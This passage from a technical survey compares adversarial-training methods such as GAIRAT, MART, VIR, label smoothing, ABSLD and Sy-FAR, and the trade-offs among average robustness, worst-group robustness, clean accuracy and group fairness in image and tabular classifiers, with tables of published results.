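Rivas and Frank state the exact condition. The gap reverses if women's true-positive rate rises, relative to men's, by more than the original gap. This is arithmetic rather than an explanation of the model's behaviour, but it makes the changes in each group easy to check. These are the rates on unmodified records:

| | Men, PGD | Men, with cap | Women, PGD | Women, with cap |
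|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, positive predictions | 24.9% | 16.5% | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| Logistic, true-positive rate | 57.6% | 41.8% | 40.2% | 44.8% |
| Network, positive predictions | 26.7% | 20.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% |
| Network, true-positive rate | 63.5% | 52.3% | 54.7% | 61.0% |

Most of the improvement in parity comes from giving men fewer favourable predictions. This accounts for 90% of the reduction in the gap in positive predictions for the logistic regression and 78% for the network. The logistic regression correctly identifies about 16 fewer of every 100 high-earning men than before, and between four and five more of every 100 high-earning women. The network correctly identifies 11 fewer men and six more women per 100 high earners of each sex. The gap in positive predictions alone would not reveal these changes, and whether they are acceptable depends on what the prediction is for.

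It is uncertain at which cap the gap reverses. At the middle cap, the logistic regression's true-positive gap under attack is −2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1 across seeds, and the gap still favours men in one of the three seeds. At the tightest cap, the gaps are about −20 points for the logistic regression and −23 for the network, too large to attribute to this variation.

### Limits of the attack

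The attack changes only six numeric fields, including age, working hours and capital gains, and leaves categories such as occupation unchanged. It does not preserve the links between fields, so some attacked records could not describe a real person. For example, it can change the number that encodes a person's education without changing the matching education category.

The training attack is also weaker than its stated radius of 0.3 suggests. It takes ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so no field can move by more than 0.10. The test attack covers radii up to 0.3, but from a single random starting point. Using one starting point makes little difference for the logistic regression, because the worst change to a record under a linear model moves every field as far as possible in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the test attack can do this. A stronger attack might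 find more errors in the neural network.

Both attacks search for changes that make the prediction wrong, not changes that increase unfairness, so the capped models' stable gaps do not show how the models would withstand an attacker who wanted to disadvantage one sex.

Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the cap but without attacks. Such a model would show whether adversarial training increases or decreases the performance lost to achieve parity. They also did not try a fixed penalty on the gap, so it remains unknown how much adjusting λ and μ during training helps.

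### Equal decisions and equal robustness

A cap on predictions limits who receives favourable decisions, whereas FARMUR, WAT and FAAL are designed to equalise how hard it is to change a decision. The Adult results show that these two goals can favour different groups. The table gives the share of each sex's correct predictions that the attack turned into errors at radius 0.3.

| Model and training | Men | Women |
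|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 18.9% | 6.3% |
| Logistic, PGD | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Logistic, PGD with cap | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Network, ordinary | 24.2% | 8.6% |
| Network, PGD | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Network, PGD with cap | 3.9% | 1.6% |

Men receive favourable predictions more often than women, but attacks also change men's predictions more often. By this measure men are the vulnerable group, so a method that equalises robustness would protect them more, while the cap on predictions takes favourable decisions away from them. Women's predictions are probably harder to change because the models classify over 90% of women as low earners in most cases, many of them presumably with high confidence. This stability doesn't help high-earning women whom the model has misclassified.

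## Splitting by individual example instead of by group

FARMUR treats every member of a group alike, although the groups overlap considerably in robustness. In Tian and colleagues' TRADES network, 262 of the 1,000 cats in the test set withstood the attack. In Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network, the attack fooled about a third of the automobiles, the most robust class. Some methods instead treat each image individually. Earlier sections covered methods that select which images to attack. The methods below attack every image and vary how much each one counts in training.

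### Misclassified images in MART

Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020). It distinguishes images that the network classifies correctly before any attack from those it already gets wrong. The network trains on attacked versions of both, but the misclassified images also carry a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Gradient descent can't use a yes-or-no split, so the loss replaces it with a probability:

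$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

Here p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of the unmodified image. The first term, boosted cross-entropy, is

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x'),y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)$$

Its first half is the usual classification loss on the attacked image, and its second half grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. With β = 5, a cat that the network recognises with probability 0.2 has an effective robustness weight of 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4, while a car recognised with probability 0.95 has a weight of 0.25. This replaces FARMUR's two losses with a continuous weighting that needs no group labels.

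### Distance to the boundary in GAIRAT

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argues that a network has too little capacity to protect every image equally. The networks tested hardly reached zero error on attacked training images within 100 epochs, although such networks easily fit unmodified images. The method therefore gives more weight to images near the decision boundary.

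Their method, GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance to the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps that the image withstands out of a maximum of K. The weight on its adversarial loss is

$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

and the program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 in each batch. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the choice of function a heuristic and leave the best one as an open question. With the common settings K = 10 and λ = −1, the weights before rescaling are:

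| Attack steps withstood | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT gives an image that withstands all ten attack steps about 1/160,000 of the weight of one the network already misclassifies. FARMUR keeps the clean loss for its robust groups, but GAIRAT applies its weights to plain PGD training, which has no clean loss, so its robust images have almost no effect on training.

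### GAIRAT's gains under stronger attacks

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training had a published robust accuracy of 53.8% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, against 46.7% for PGD training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network and changed one part of the attack, multiplying the network's raw class scores by 10 before turning them into probabilities. This doesn't change any prediction, but it changes the direction in which PGD moves the image.

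| Training | 20-step PGD, published | PGD with restarts, published | 20-step PGD, scores × 10 | PGD with restarts, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.7% | 46.1% | 52.6% | 50.0% |
| GAIRAT | 53.8% | 50.3% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

The scaling makes the attack weaker against PGD training and much stronger against GAIRAT. If each network is judged by its worst result, GAIRAT trails by about three points instead of leading. A 200-step PGD attack had not exposed this weakness.

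The scaling may work because it directs more of PGD's push towards the easiest wrong class. PGD pushes an image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the raw scores for a cat image are 1.0 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.5 for each of the other eight classes. The probabilities are then so even that only 14% of the push goes towards "dog", the easiest target. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises that share to 72%. BAT's flattened confidences probably misdirected PGD in the same way.

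Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) did when they tested their own method, VIR, in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over four runs. The last column is for a larger network, and the others are for a ResNet-18. MAIL is another reweighting method, based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class.

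| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.1% | 51.6% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| TRADES | 83.6% | 52.1% | 48.3% | 53.1% |
| MART | 80.3% | 54.0% | 47.6% | 51.2% |
| GAIRAT | 83.3% | 54.9% | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| MAIL | 84.3% | 55.3% | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| VIR with PGD training | 84.6% | 56.4% | 48.2% | 51.9% |
| VIR with TRADES | 82.0% | 54.9% | 51.0% | 54.6% |

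Every reweighting method has higher accuracy than PGD training when the attack is PGD. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT's accuracy is 15 points lower than PGD training's on the smaller network and almost 10 points lower on the larger one. GAIRAT also trails PGD training on CIFAR-100, SVHN and a 200-class version of ImageNet. On the larger network, GAIRAT's accuracy is 57.1% under the PGD attack but only 52.0% under the Square attack, which has no access to the weights. An attack with less information shouldn't be more effective, so the gradients that PGD relies on must be misleading.

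MART also loses its advantage, though it does not collapse. This qualifies Tian and colleagues' finding that, of the defences they tested, MART had the highest average robustness under PGD. Under AutoAttack, MART still slightly outperforms PGD training on CIFAR-100 (25.3% against 24.8%) and on the 200-class ImageNet (19.2% against 18.1%).

### Vulnerability-aware reweighting

VIR combines two signs of weakness: low confidence in the correct class before the attack, and a large change in the prediction under it. The weight of an image is

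$$w = \alpha\, e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \beta_0$$

where α, γ and β₀ are constants. Fakorede and colleagues set the weight to 1 for the first 75 epochs, because an untrained network says little about which images are vulnerable. With PGD training, w then multiplies the whole loss. With TRADES, it multiplies only the penalty, which gives each image its own robustness weight.

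In the TRADES version, α is 8, γ is 3 and β₀ is 1.6. A car image recognised with probability 0.9 and with a KL divergence of 0.05 under attack gets a weight of 1.63, while a cat image with 0.3 for both values gets 2.58. The car image still contributes to training, whereas GAIRAT would give it almost no weight if it withstood the attack. Fakorede and colleagues think that GAIRAT and MAIL fail under strong attacks because they neglect the less vulnerable images.

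VIR's gain of 2.7 points over TRADES under AutoAttack is not all due to weighting images differently. The TRADES baseline on the ResNet-18 used a robustness weight of 4. VIR starts from 5 and multiplies it by at least 1.6, so after epoch 75 every image has a weight of 8 or more. A uniform increase would also tend to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, and VIR's clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. TRADES with a weight of 8 or 9 for every image would have been a fairer baseline. VIR with PGD training does not have this advantage, and its gain is 4.8 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, which is within the variation between runs.

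VIR sets each image's weight using no class information beyond the image's correct label. When summed by class, the weights still follow the familiar ranking, with cats receiving the largest total and automobiles the smallest. Fakorede and colleagues report better accuracy on the harder classes, but they show this only under PGD, the attack that overstated the robustness of every reweighting method in the table.

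### Hard images and robust overfitting

GAIRAT and VIR are both based on the assumption that training should put the most emphasis on the images that are hardest for the network. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found reasons to doubt this in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack throughout training, then trained new networks on subsets of 10,000 images, with 1,000 from each class.

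When PGD training used only the easiest 10,000 images, test robustness did not decline as training went on. With a random 10,000, it declined, as is usual in robust overfitting. With the hardest 10,000, training failed and the overfitting was even worse. Ordinary training on the same kind of hard subset still reached reasonable accuracy, so the images themselves are of some use. Some of the hardest images are ambiguous or mislabeled.

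The same pattern appeared when Liu and colleagues trained on all the images. The loss on easy images fell first. Late in training, the loss on the hardest images began to fall quickly, and robust error on the test set rose at the same time. The timing alone doesn't prove that fitting the hard images caused the rise in error.

Their theory supports this. In a simplified problem, two classes form clouds of points on either side of a boundary, and some pairs of clouds lie closer together than others. A linear classifier learns the direction between the classes less accurately when it is trained on a close pair, whose points are harder to classify. If r is the distance of a test cloud's centre from the boundary and g (between 0 and 1) measures how accurate the learned direction is, the error under an attack of size ε is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds rg − ε. For example,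 if r is 3, and g is 0.9 after training on easy points and 0.6 after training on hard ones, the errors are 0.3% and 3.6% without an attack, and 4.5% and 21.2% with ε = 1. Training on hard points instead of easy ones therefore adds more error under attack.

The failure of GAIRAT, which Liu and colleagues cite in support of their view, is weaker evidence than it seems, because GAIRAT also ignores the robust images, and Fakorede and colleagues attribute its failure to that. Liu and colleagues themselves found that adding harder images to the easy ones still helped if training stopped before overfitting began.

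### How an attack makes hard images harder

The most direct tests come from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their first theorem concerns a linear classifier and two correctly classified images, a hard one at distance d₁ from the boundary and an easy one at a larger distance d₂. They measure difficulty by the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly the image pulls on the weights during training. For images of similar norm, this is proportional to σ(−d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An attack of size ε reduces both distances by ε. The theorem states that the gap in difficulty then widens, if ε is less than (d₁ + d₂)/2:

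$$\sigma(-d_1)-\sigma(-d_2) \;<\; \sigma(-(d_1-\varepsilon))-\sigma(-(d_2-\varepsilon))$$

If the distances are 1 and 4 and the attack has size 1, the hard image's difficulty rises from 0.27 to 0.50 and the easy image's from 0.02 to 0.05, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45.

This means that attacks make hard images harder to learn, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. To argue for leaving them out, Lee and colleagues use a second model, in which robust accuracy always falls as the number of hard training images grows. The model assumes that a hard image has no feature that survives an attack, only fragile features and one that the network can memorise but not use on new images. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the conclusion needs support from experiments.

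A network adversarially trained with the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images could classify up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network trained without them got 0%. The 0% is less surprising given that these images were chosen because they were misclassified through most of training. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy on the test set fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%, so learning their correct labels contributed almost nothing to average robustness. Removing the images raised robust test accuracy to 48.8%.

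### Removing the 10,000 hardest images

In their main pruning experiment, Lee and colleagues removed either the hardest or the easiest fifth of the CIFAR-10 images used to train a wide network on PGD examples. They measured robustness with A³, the automated attack also used to test DAFA.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
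| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Training on fewer images increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing more than about 20% of the images began to reverse the robustness gain, and the best cut-off varied with the attack radius.

Because the right cut-off is hard to find, Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the hard images and soften their labels. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 on the correct class. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), asks for

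$$1-(1-\lambda)s$$

where s is the image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the target for the hardest image. The other classes share the rest equally. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5, so an image of difficulty 0.2 has a target of 0.9, and the hardest has a target of 0.5. The network no longer has to memorise a confident answer for an image it can't otherwise learn. With TRADES, the softer labels affect only the clean loss.

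The comparison includes uniform smoothing with about the same average amount. All figures are robust accuracies under A³ at radius 8.

| Dataset and training | Unchanged | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 51.8% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.1% | 54.6% | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 27.4% | 28.1% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.1% | 29.0% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
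| SVHN, PGD | 35.2% | 40.9% | 38.4% | 42.0% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% | 49.1% |
| STL-10, PGD | 33.1% | 33.2% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.2% | 34.9% | 34.0% | 36.1% |

DPLS ranks first in every row, and on CIFAR-10 it lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The tables give no margins of error, so some of the smaller gains from pruning could be due to chance. DPLS's consistency across eight comparisons is more convincing than any single figure. Reducing the loss weight of hard images in the same proportion worked less well, reaching 53.2% on CIFAR-10 under PGD training and lowering clean accuracy more.

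### Easy and hard classes

Lee and colleagues also checked whether DPLS helps only the strong classes. They divided CIFAR-10 into five easy classes (aeroplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck) and five hard ones (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog). The easy-class figures for TRADES below are inferred from the overall accuracies, which is possible because the classes are equal in size.

| Training | Easy classes | Hard classes |
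|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.6% | 36.0% |
| PGD with DPLS | 68.7% | 39.4% |
| TRADES | about 68.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES with DPLS | about 70.2% | 40.2% |

Both halves improve. Under PGD training, the hard classes gain 3.5 points and the easy ones 1.0, so the gap between them narrows. Under TRADES, the gap seems to widen slightly. There are no separate figures for cats, and an average over five classes could rise even if the weakest class got worse.

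The pruning results are not broken down by class, which matters more here because the 10,000 hardest images come disproportionately from the hard classes. The average gain of 1.6 points is consistent with a gain of about four points for the easy classes and a loss of one for the hard ones. Another experiment makes such a loss more plausible. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of all images raised robust accuracy from 54.1% to 54.6%, but removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.2%. Three other measures of difficulty gave the same ordering. Most of the benefit therefore depended on removing more images from the classes that were already worst off.

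### From hard images to vulnerable groups

FARMUR applies its full robust loss to the groups with the lowest scores. This only appears to be what Liu and Lee and their colleagues warn against, because a vulnerable class is not a collection of hard images in their sense. When Losch and colleagues attacked only cats during training, the network became robust on half of the test cat images. A network trained adversarially on only Lee and colleagues' 10,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

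The effect of extra weight also depends on which part of the loss it falls on. A network can lower the cross-entropy loss on a hard image by memorising its label. Liu and colleagues point out that the TRADES penalty, which ignores the label, sets an easier target for images that the network misclassifies anyway. An ablation by Fakorede and colleagues fits this explanation. Weighting images by low confidence alone lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points when the weight fell on the loss of PGD training, and raised it by 1.6 points when it fell on the TRADES penalty, although the higher average penalty may account for some of the rise. FARMUR's extra term for vulnerable groups is the TRADES penalty, so it is probably less exposed to the problem than GAIRAT was. FARMUR could also keep the penalty on every image in a vulnerable group and use softer labels for the hardest ones.

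Removing hard images is riskier when the images show people. On UTKFace, a face can be hard because its age label is wrong, because the photograph is poor, or because the training set contains few people who look like that. Difficulty scores don't separate these cases. Deleting images of the last kind would remove what little data the network has about those people, and since average robustness might go up, the change would look like an improvement on the usual test.

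Lee and colleagues' second model implies that removing hard images from training would do no harm, because in that model, training on more hard images lowers robustness on new hard images too. That conclusion depends on hard images having no robust features in common. This may well be true of odd pictures of cats, but people who are hard to classify because the dataset contains few of them probably do share such features, and more photographs of them could then help. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested demographic groups. A useful experiment would remove the hardest tenth of UTKFace, first overall and then within each race, and measure robustness by race and age on held-out images. Until someone has done this, softening the labels is the safer choice, because it keeps every person in the training set.

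## The trade-off among average robustness, worst-group robustness and clean accuracy

A classifier uses the same decision boundary for every group. The boundary that causes the fewest errors on unmodified inputs may differ from the one that causes the fewest under attack, and a third may be best for the weakest group. Average robustness, worst-group robustness and clean accuracy can therefore conflict even with unlimited data and training that finds the best possible model.

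### Two classes with different spreads

Xu and colleagues demonstrated part of this conflict in a problem they could solve exactly. Two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions, one centred at −θ and the other at θ, where every coordinate of θ equals η. The second class's standard deviation is K times the first's, with K > 1, so it is harder to classify because more of its points fall on the other class's side. The best linear classifier weights every coordinate equally, which leaves only the position of the threshold on the line through the two centres to choose.

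Suppose the narrow class has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class has its centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns every point to the right of a threshold t to the wide class. If an attacker can move each point by ε, the error rates are

$$E_{\mathrm{narrow}} = \Phi\big(-(t+2-\varepsilon)\big), \qquad E_{\mathrm{wide}} = \Phi\Big(-\frac{2-t-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)$$

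where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Setting ε to 0 gives the clean errors. The table uses ε = 0.5 for the attack.

| Goal | Threshold | Clean error: narrow, wide | Clean average | Error under attack: narrow, wide | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest clean errors | −0.34 | 4.8%, 12.1% | 8.5% | 12.3%, 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Fewest errors under attack | −0.08 | 2.8%, 14.9% | 8.8% | 7.8%, 21.5% | 14.6% |
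| Equal clean errors | −0.67 | 9.1%, 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.2%, 13.9% | 17.1% |
| Lowest worst-class error under attack | −0.50 | 6.7%, 10.6% | 8.6% | 15.9%, 15.9% | 15.9% |

Each goal needs a different threshold. Training for average robustness moves the threshold from −0.34 to −0.08, towards the wide class. The attack shifts every point by half a standard deviation of the narrow class but only a quarter of a standard deviation of the wide class, so it brings more narrow-class points to the boundary. At −0.34, a small move to the right prevents errors on the narrow class at a rate of 0.20 per unit and adds errors on the wide class at a rate of 0.13. Moving the threshold further right lowers the average error under attack until the two rates are equal, at −0.08.

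After this move, the classifier does worse on the wide class, both on unmodified points and under attack. Xu and colleagues prove that, for every K above 1 and every attack smaller than η, clean error rises for the wide class and falls for the narrow class. They also trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on simulated points and saw the boundary move the same way.

Moving the threshold from −0.08 to −0.50 lowers the worst-class error under attack by 5.6 points and raises the average error under attack by 1.2 points, an increase of 0.22 points for each point of worst-class improvement. The average clean error falls slightly.

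The proof assumes Gaussian clouds, equal class sizes and a linear classifier. It also makes spread the only source of difficulty, whereas cats are hard to classify mainly because they resemble dogs. In many dimensions, a point's distance from the two centres is a good clue to which cloud it came from. A deep network can use this information because its boundaries can be curved, but a linear classifier can't.

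Two of the model's predictions are also wrong for CIFAR-10. The model predicts that adversarial training raises clean accuracy on the easy class, but in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, clean accuracy on automobiles fell by about four points. It also predicts that the hard class becomes less robust, but robust accuracy on cats rose from zero to 17%. The model explains why adversarial training favours easy classes, but not how much accuracy or robustness each class of a real dataset will gain or lose.

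### Equalising accuracy moves the boundary the other way

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, used the same two clouds, in one dimension, to study a network trained for equal accuracy instead of robustness. Their training objective penalises differences between each group's loss and the overall loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_a \big|L_a(\theta) - L(\theta)\big|$$

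As λ grows, the errors of the two classes become equal. This requires the threshold to lie the same number of standard deviations from both centres, at −2 + 4/(K + 1), or −0.67 in the example. Points are dense there because it is close to the centre of the narrow class, so an attacker can push many of them across the threshold.

Tran and colleagues prove that, within stated limits on K and ε, the fair threshold always lies on the narrow class's side of the ordinary threshold and the robust threshold lies on the other side. The average error under attack is highest for the fair classifier, lower for the ordinary one and lowest for the robust one. In the example, these averages are 17.1%, 15.1% and 14.6%.

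They identify the mean distance to the boundary as the link between the two goals, and prove that the fair threshold minimises it among thresholds between the centres. In the example, however, the mean varies only slightly (2.13 for the fair threshold, 2.14 for the ordinary one and 2.16 for the robust one), while the error under attack differs by up to 2.5 percentage points. An attack can change the classification of only the points within ε of the boundary, and the mean distance is a poor guide to how many there are.

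FARMUR scores each class by its mean distance from the boundary, counting errors as zero. At the robust threshold, the narrow class scores 1.93 and the wide class 2.24, because the wide class has more points far from the boundary. FARMUR would therefore label the narrow class vulnerable and switch the wide class to the clean loss, although the wide class has almost three times the narrow class's error under attack.

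Tran and colleagues conclude that fairness (equal clean accuracy) and robustness (the lowest average error under attack) are impossible to achieve together in this task. Equal robustness across groups is a different goal, and the threshold of −0.50 achieves it but lowers average robustness by 1.2 points.

Their proof also assumes that the group is the class label, so it does not cover a network that predicts age when the protected groups are races. The fair classifier in the proof was not adversarially trained, unlike every network that FARMUR retrains. Tran and colleagues report a similar pattern in larger image networks, which supports their explanation but does not extend the proof.

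### Sharper labels for hard classes

Experiments are needed to measure how much average robustness a real network loses when its weakest class is made more robust, and their results are comparable only when one team has tested all the methods in the same way. Zhao and colleagues ran the widest such comparison discussed here on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, to test their own method.

Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD) builds on RSLAD, a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger, already trained "teacher". In RSLAD, the student must match the teacher's probabilities for the unmodified image, whether or not an attacker has altered the student's input. ABSLD gives each class its own temperature, a number that divides the teacher's class scores before they become probabilities. For example, if the scores for a cat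 image are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", and there are no other classes, the probability of "cat" is 67% at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2.

After every epoch, the temperature τ of class k changes according to the student's current loss R on that class:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - 0.1\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j |R_j-\bar R|}$$

Here R̄ is the average over the classes. A class with an above-average loss gets a lower temperature, which makes its labels sharper and trains the student to be more confident. Each class has one temperature for unmodified images and another for attacked ones.

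In a preliminary test, Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by training without a teacher. They compared softening the labels of every class by 0.2 with softening hard classes by 0.05 and easy ones by 0.35. The second setting raised the robust accuracy of the two hardest classes under PGD from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, and the average hardly changed.

This may still be consistent with the finding of Lee and colleagues that softer labels for the hardest images improved robustness, because one scheme adjusts labels by class and the other by image. A hard class contains many images that the network can learn, and those benefit from a firm label, while a few odd or mislabelled images may not. A combined scheme could sharpen the labels of a hard class but soften them for its hardest images.

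### Nine methods under AutoAttack

Zhao and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size. One maximises the usual classification loss. The other maximises a loss that doesn't change when all class scores are multiplied by a constant, so flattened confidences cannot misdirect it as they misdirected PGD against GAIRAT. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square, uses random search and needs no gradients.

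These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Spread" is the standard deviation between classes divided by the average.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.0% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 16.8% | 0.385 |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 67.6% | 48.2% | 25.9% | 0.350 |
| FRL | 82.3% | 64.6% | 46.5% | 28.1% | 0.280 |
| BAT | 86.7% | 72.3% | 48.2% | 20.7% | 0.341 |
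| CFA | 78.6% | 63.6% | 50.4% | 26.7% | 0.296 |
| WAT | 81.1% | 69.4% | 46.0% | 29.5% | 0.276 |
| DAFA | 82.1% | 67.6% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 0.297 |
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 0.304 |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 31.0% | 0.256 |

No method is best on every measure. BAT has the highest clean accuracy but the second-lowest worst-class robustness. RSLAD has the highest average robustness, but its worst-class robustness is no higher than that of TRADES. ABSLD has the highest worst-class robustness and ranks third in average robustness, just behind CFA.

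Most methods kept the training settings of their original papers, so the differences between rows are not due only to how each method treats weak classes. ABSLD and RSLAD also learn from a teacher, unlike the others. The cleanest comparison is between those two, because ABSLD is RSLAD with class temperatures added. A version of RSLAD that reweights classes instead, with the same shared settings, reached 50.7% on average and 25.4% on the worst class. This reweighting rule therefore did not improve the result for the weakest class, while the temperatures improved it by 5.5 points.

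### The price of a worst-class point

The table shows how much average robustness ABSLD loses relative to RSLAD for each percentage point of worst-class robustness it gains, based on the published AutoAttack results. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, "worst" means the average of the weakest tenth of the classes.

| Dataset and network | Change in clean accuracy | Average robustness lost | Worst-class robustness gained | Lost per point gained |
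|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-v2 | −2.1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.77 |

Raising robust accuracy on the weakest classes by one point sacrifices two to four times as much on the datasets with many classes as on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18. This may be partly because the networks start with low robust accuracy on those classes. Under RSLAD, it was below 4% on the weakest tenth of CIFAR-100 classes.

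The loss in average robustness per point of worst-class gain can also grow as a method raises worst-class robustness further. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues added class-specific loss weights and attack radii to ABSLD. Robustness on the weakest class rose by another 4.0 points, to 35.0%, while average robustness fell by another 1.1 points, or 0.27 for each point gained. Most of that gain came with the radii, which could reach twice the usual value for hard classes and hardly shrank for easy ones. This supports FRL and DAFA in the dispute over whether hard classes should get larger or smaller radii, at least when the training includes a loss on unmodified images.

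Compared with TRADES, the methods built on it lose different amounts of average robust accuracy for each point they gain on the weakest class: 0.74 points for FRL, 0.61 for WAT and 0.04 for DAFA. CFA improves both average and weakest-class robust accuracy but loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy. The ratio doesn't apply to BAT because its robust accuracy on the weakest class fell.

Rivas and Frank trained with five different caps on predictions in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, so their results show more clearly how the loss of accuracy grows. The table gives the balanced accuracy lost under attack for each point that the gap in positive predictions between men and women narrowed.

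| Tightening the cap | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| From no cap to 0.025 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| From 0.025 to 0.015 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| From 0.015 to 0.005 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

At least in this dataset, a developer who insists on complete parity must give up two to three times as much per point to close the last part of the gap between groups as to close the first.

### Symmetric errors in face recognition

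All these methods are designed to reduce unequal robustness, but in *Sy-FAR* (USENIX Security 2026), Najjar, Ronen and Sharif argue that equal robustness is often the wrong target. A face-recognition system will mix up two sisters more often than two strangers, so perfect equality might require making the system worse for everyone else.

Their alternative is symmetry: attacks should turn person i into person j about as often as they turn j into i. During training, the program attacks a batch and averages the predicted probabilities for each true class. This gives a matrix C, in which C_ij is the average probability of class j for attacked images of class i. The penalty for each pair of classes is

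$$\frac{|C_{ij}-C_{ji}|}{C_{ij}+C_{ji}+c}\,\big(C_{ij}+C_{ji}\big)$$

where c is 1/K for K classes. The program adds these penalties, with a weight, to the losses on clean and attacked images. Without c, the two sums would cancel and leave the plain difference. With ten classes, c is 0.1. A pair with error rates of 30% and 10% then has a penalty of 0.16, most of its difference of 0.20, while a pair with rates of 3% and 1% has a penalty of 0.006, under a third of its difference. The constant thus makes training concentrate on common confusions.

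Symmetric errors between classes do not guarantee that the classes are equally robust. If attacks make a model classify 40% of cats as dogs and 40% of dogs as cats but never succeed on cars, the errors are symmetric, but robust accuracy is 60% for cats and dogs and 100% for cars.

Najjar and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten celebrities, five men and five women. The attacker wears spectacles with a printed pattern, so the attack can change only the pixels inside the frames, but it can change them strongly. The second test replaced two of the women with two sisters. The first two tests used the VGG-16 architecture, and the third used a different one, the Vision Transformer. SpecNorm, an earlier method, penalises the overall size of the errors in the same kind of matrix. All figures are averages over ten runs.

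| Training | Ten celebrities: average, worst | With two sisters: average, worst | Vision Transformer: average, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 58.3%, 2.5% | 68.6%, 28.7% | 63.2%, 32.3% |
| FAAL | 71.3%, 40.2% | 70.7%, 0.8% | 60.1%, 22.0% |
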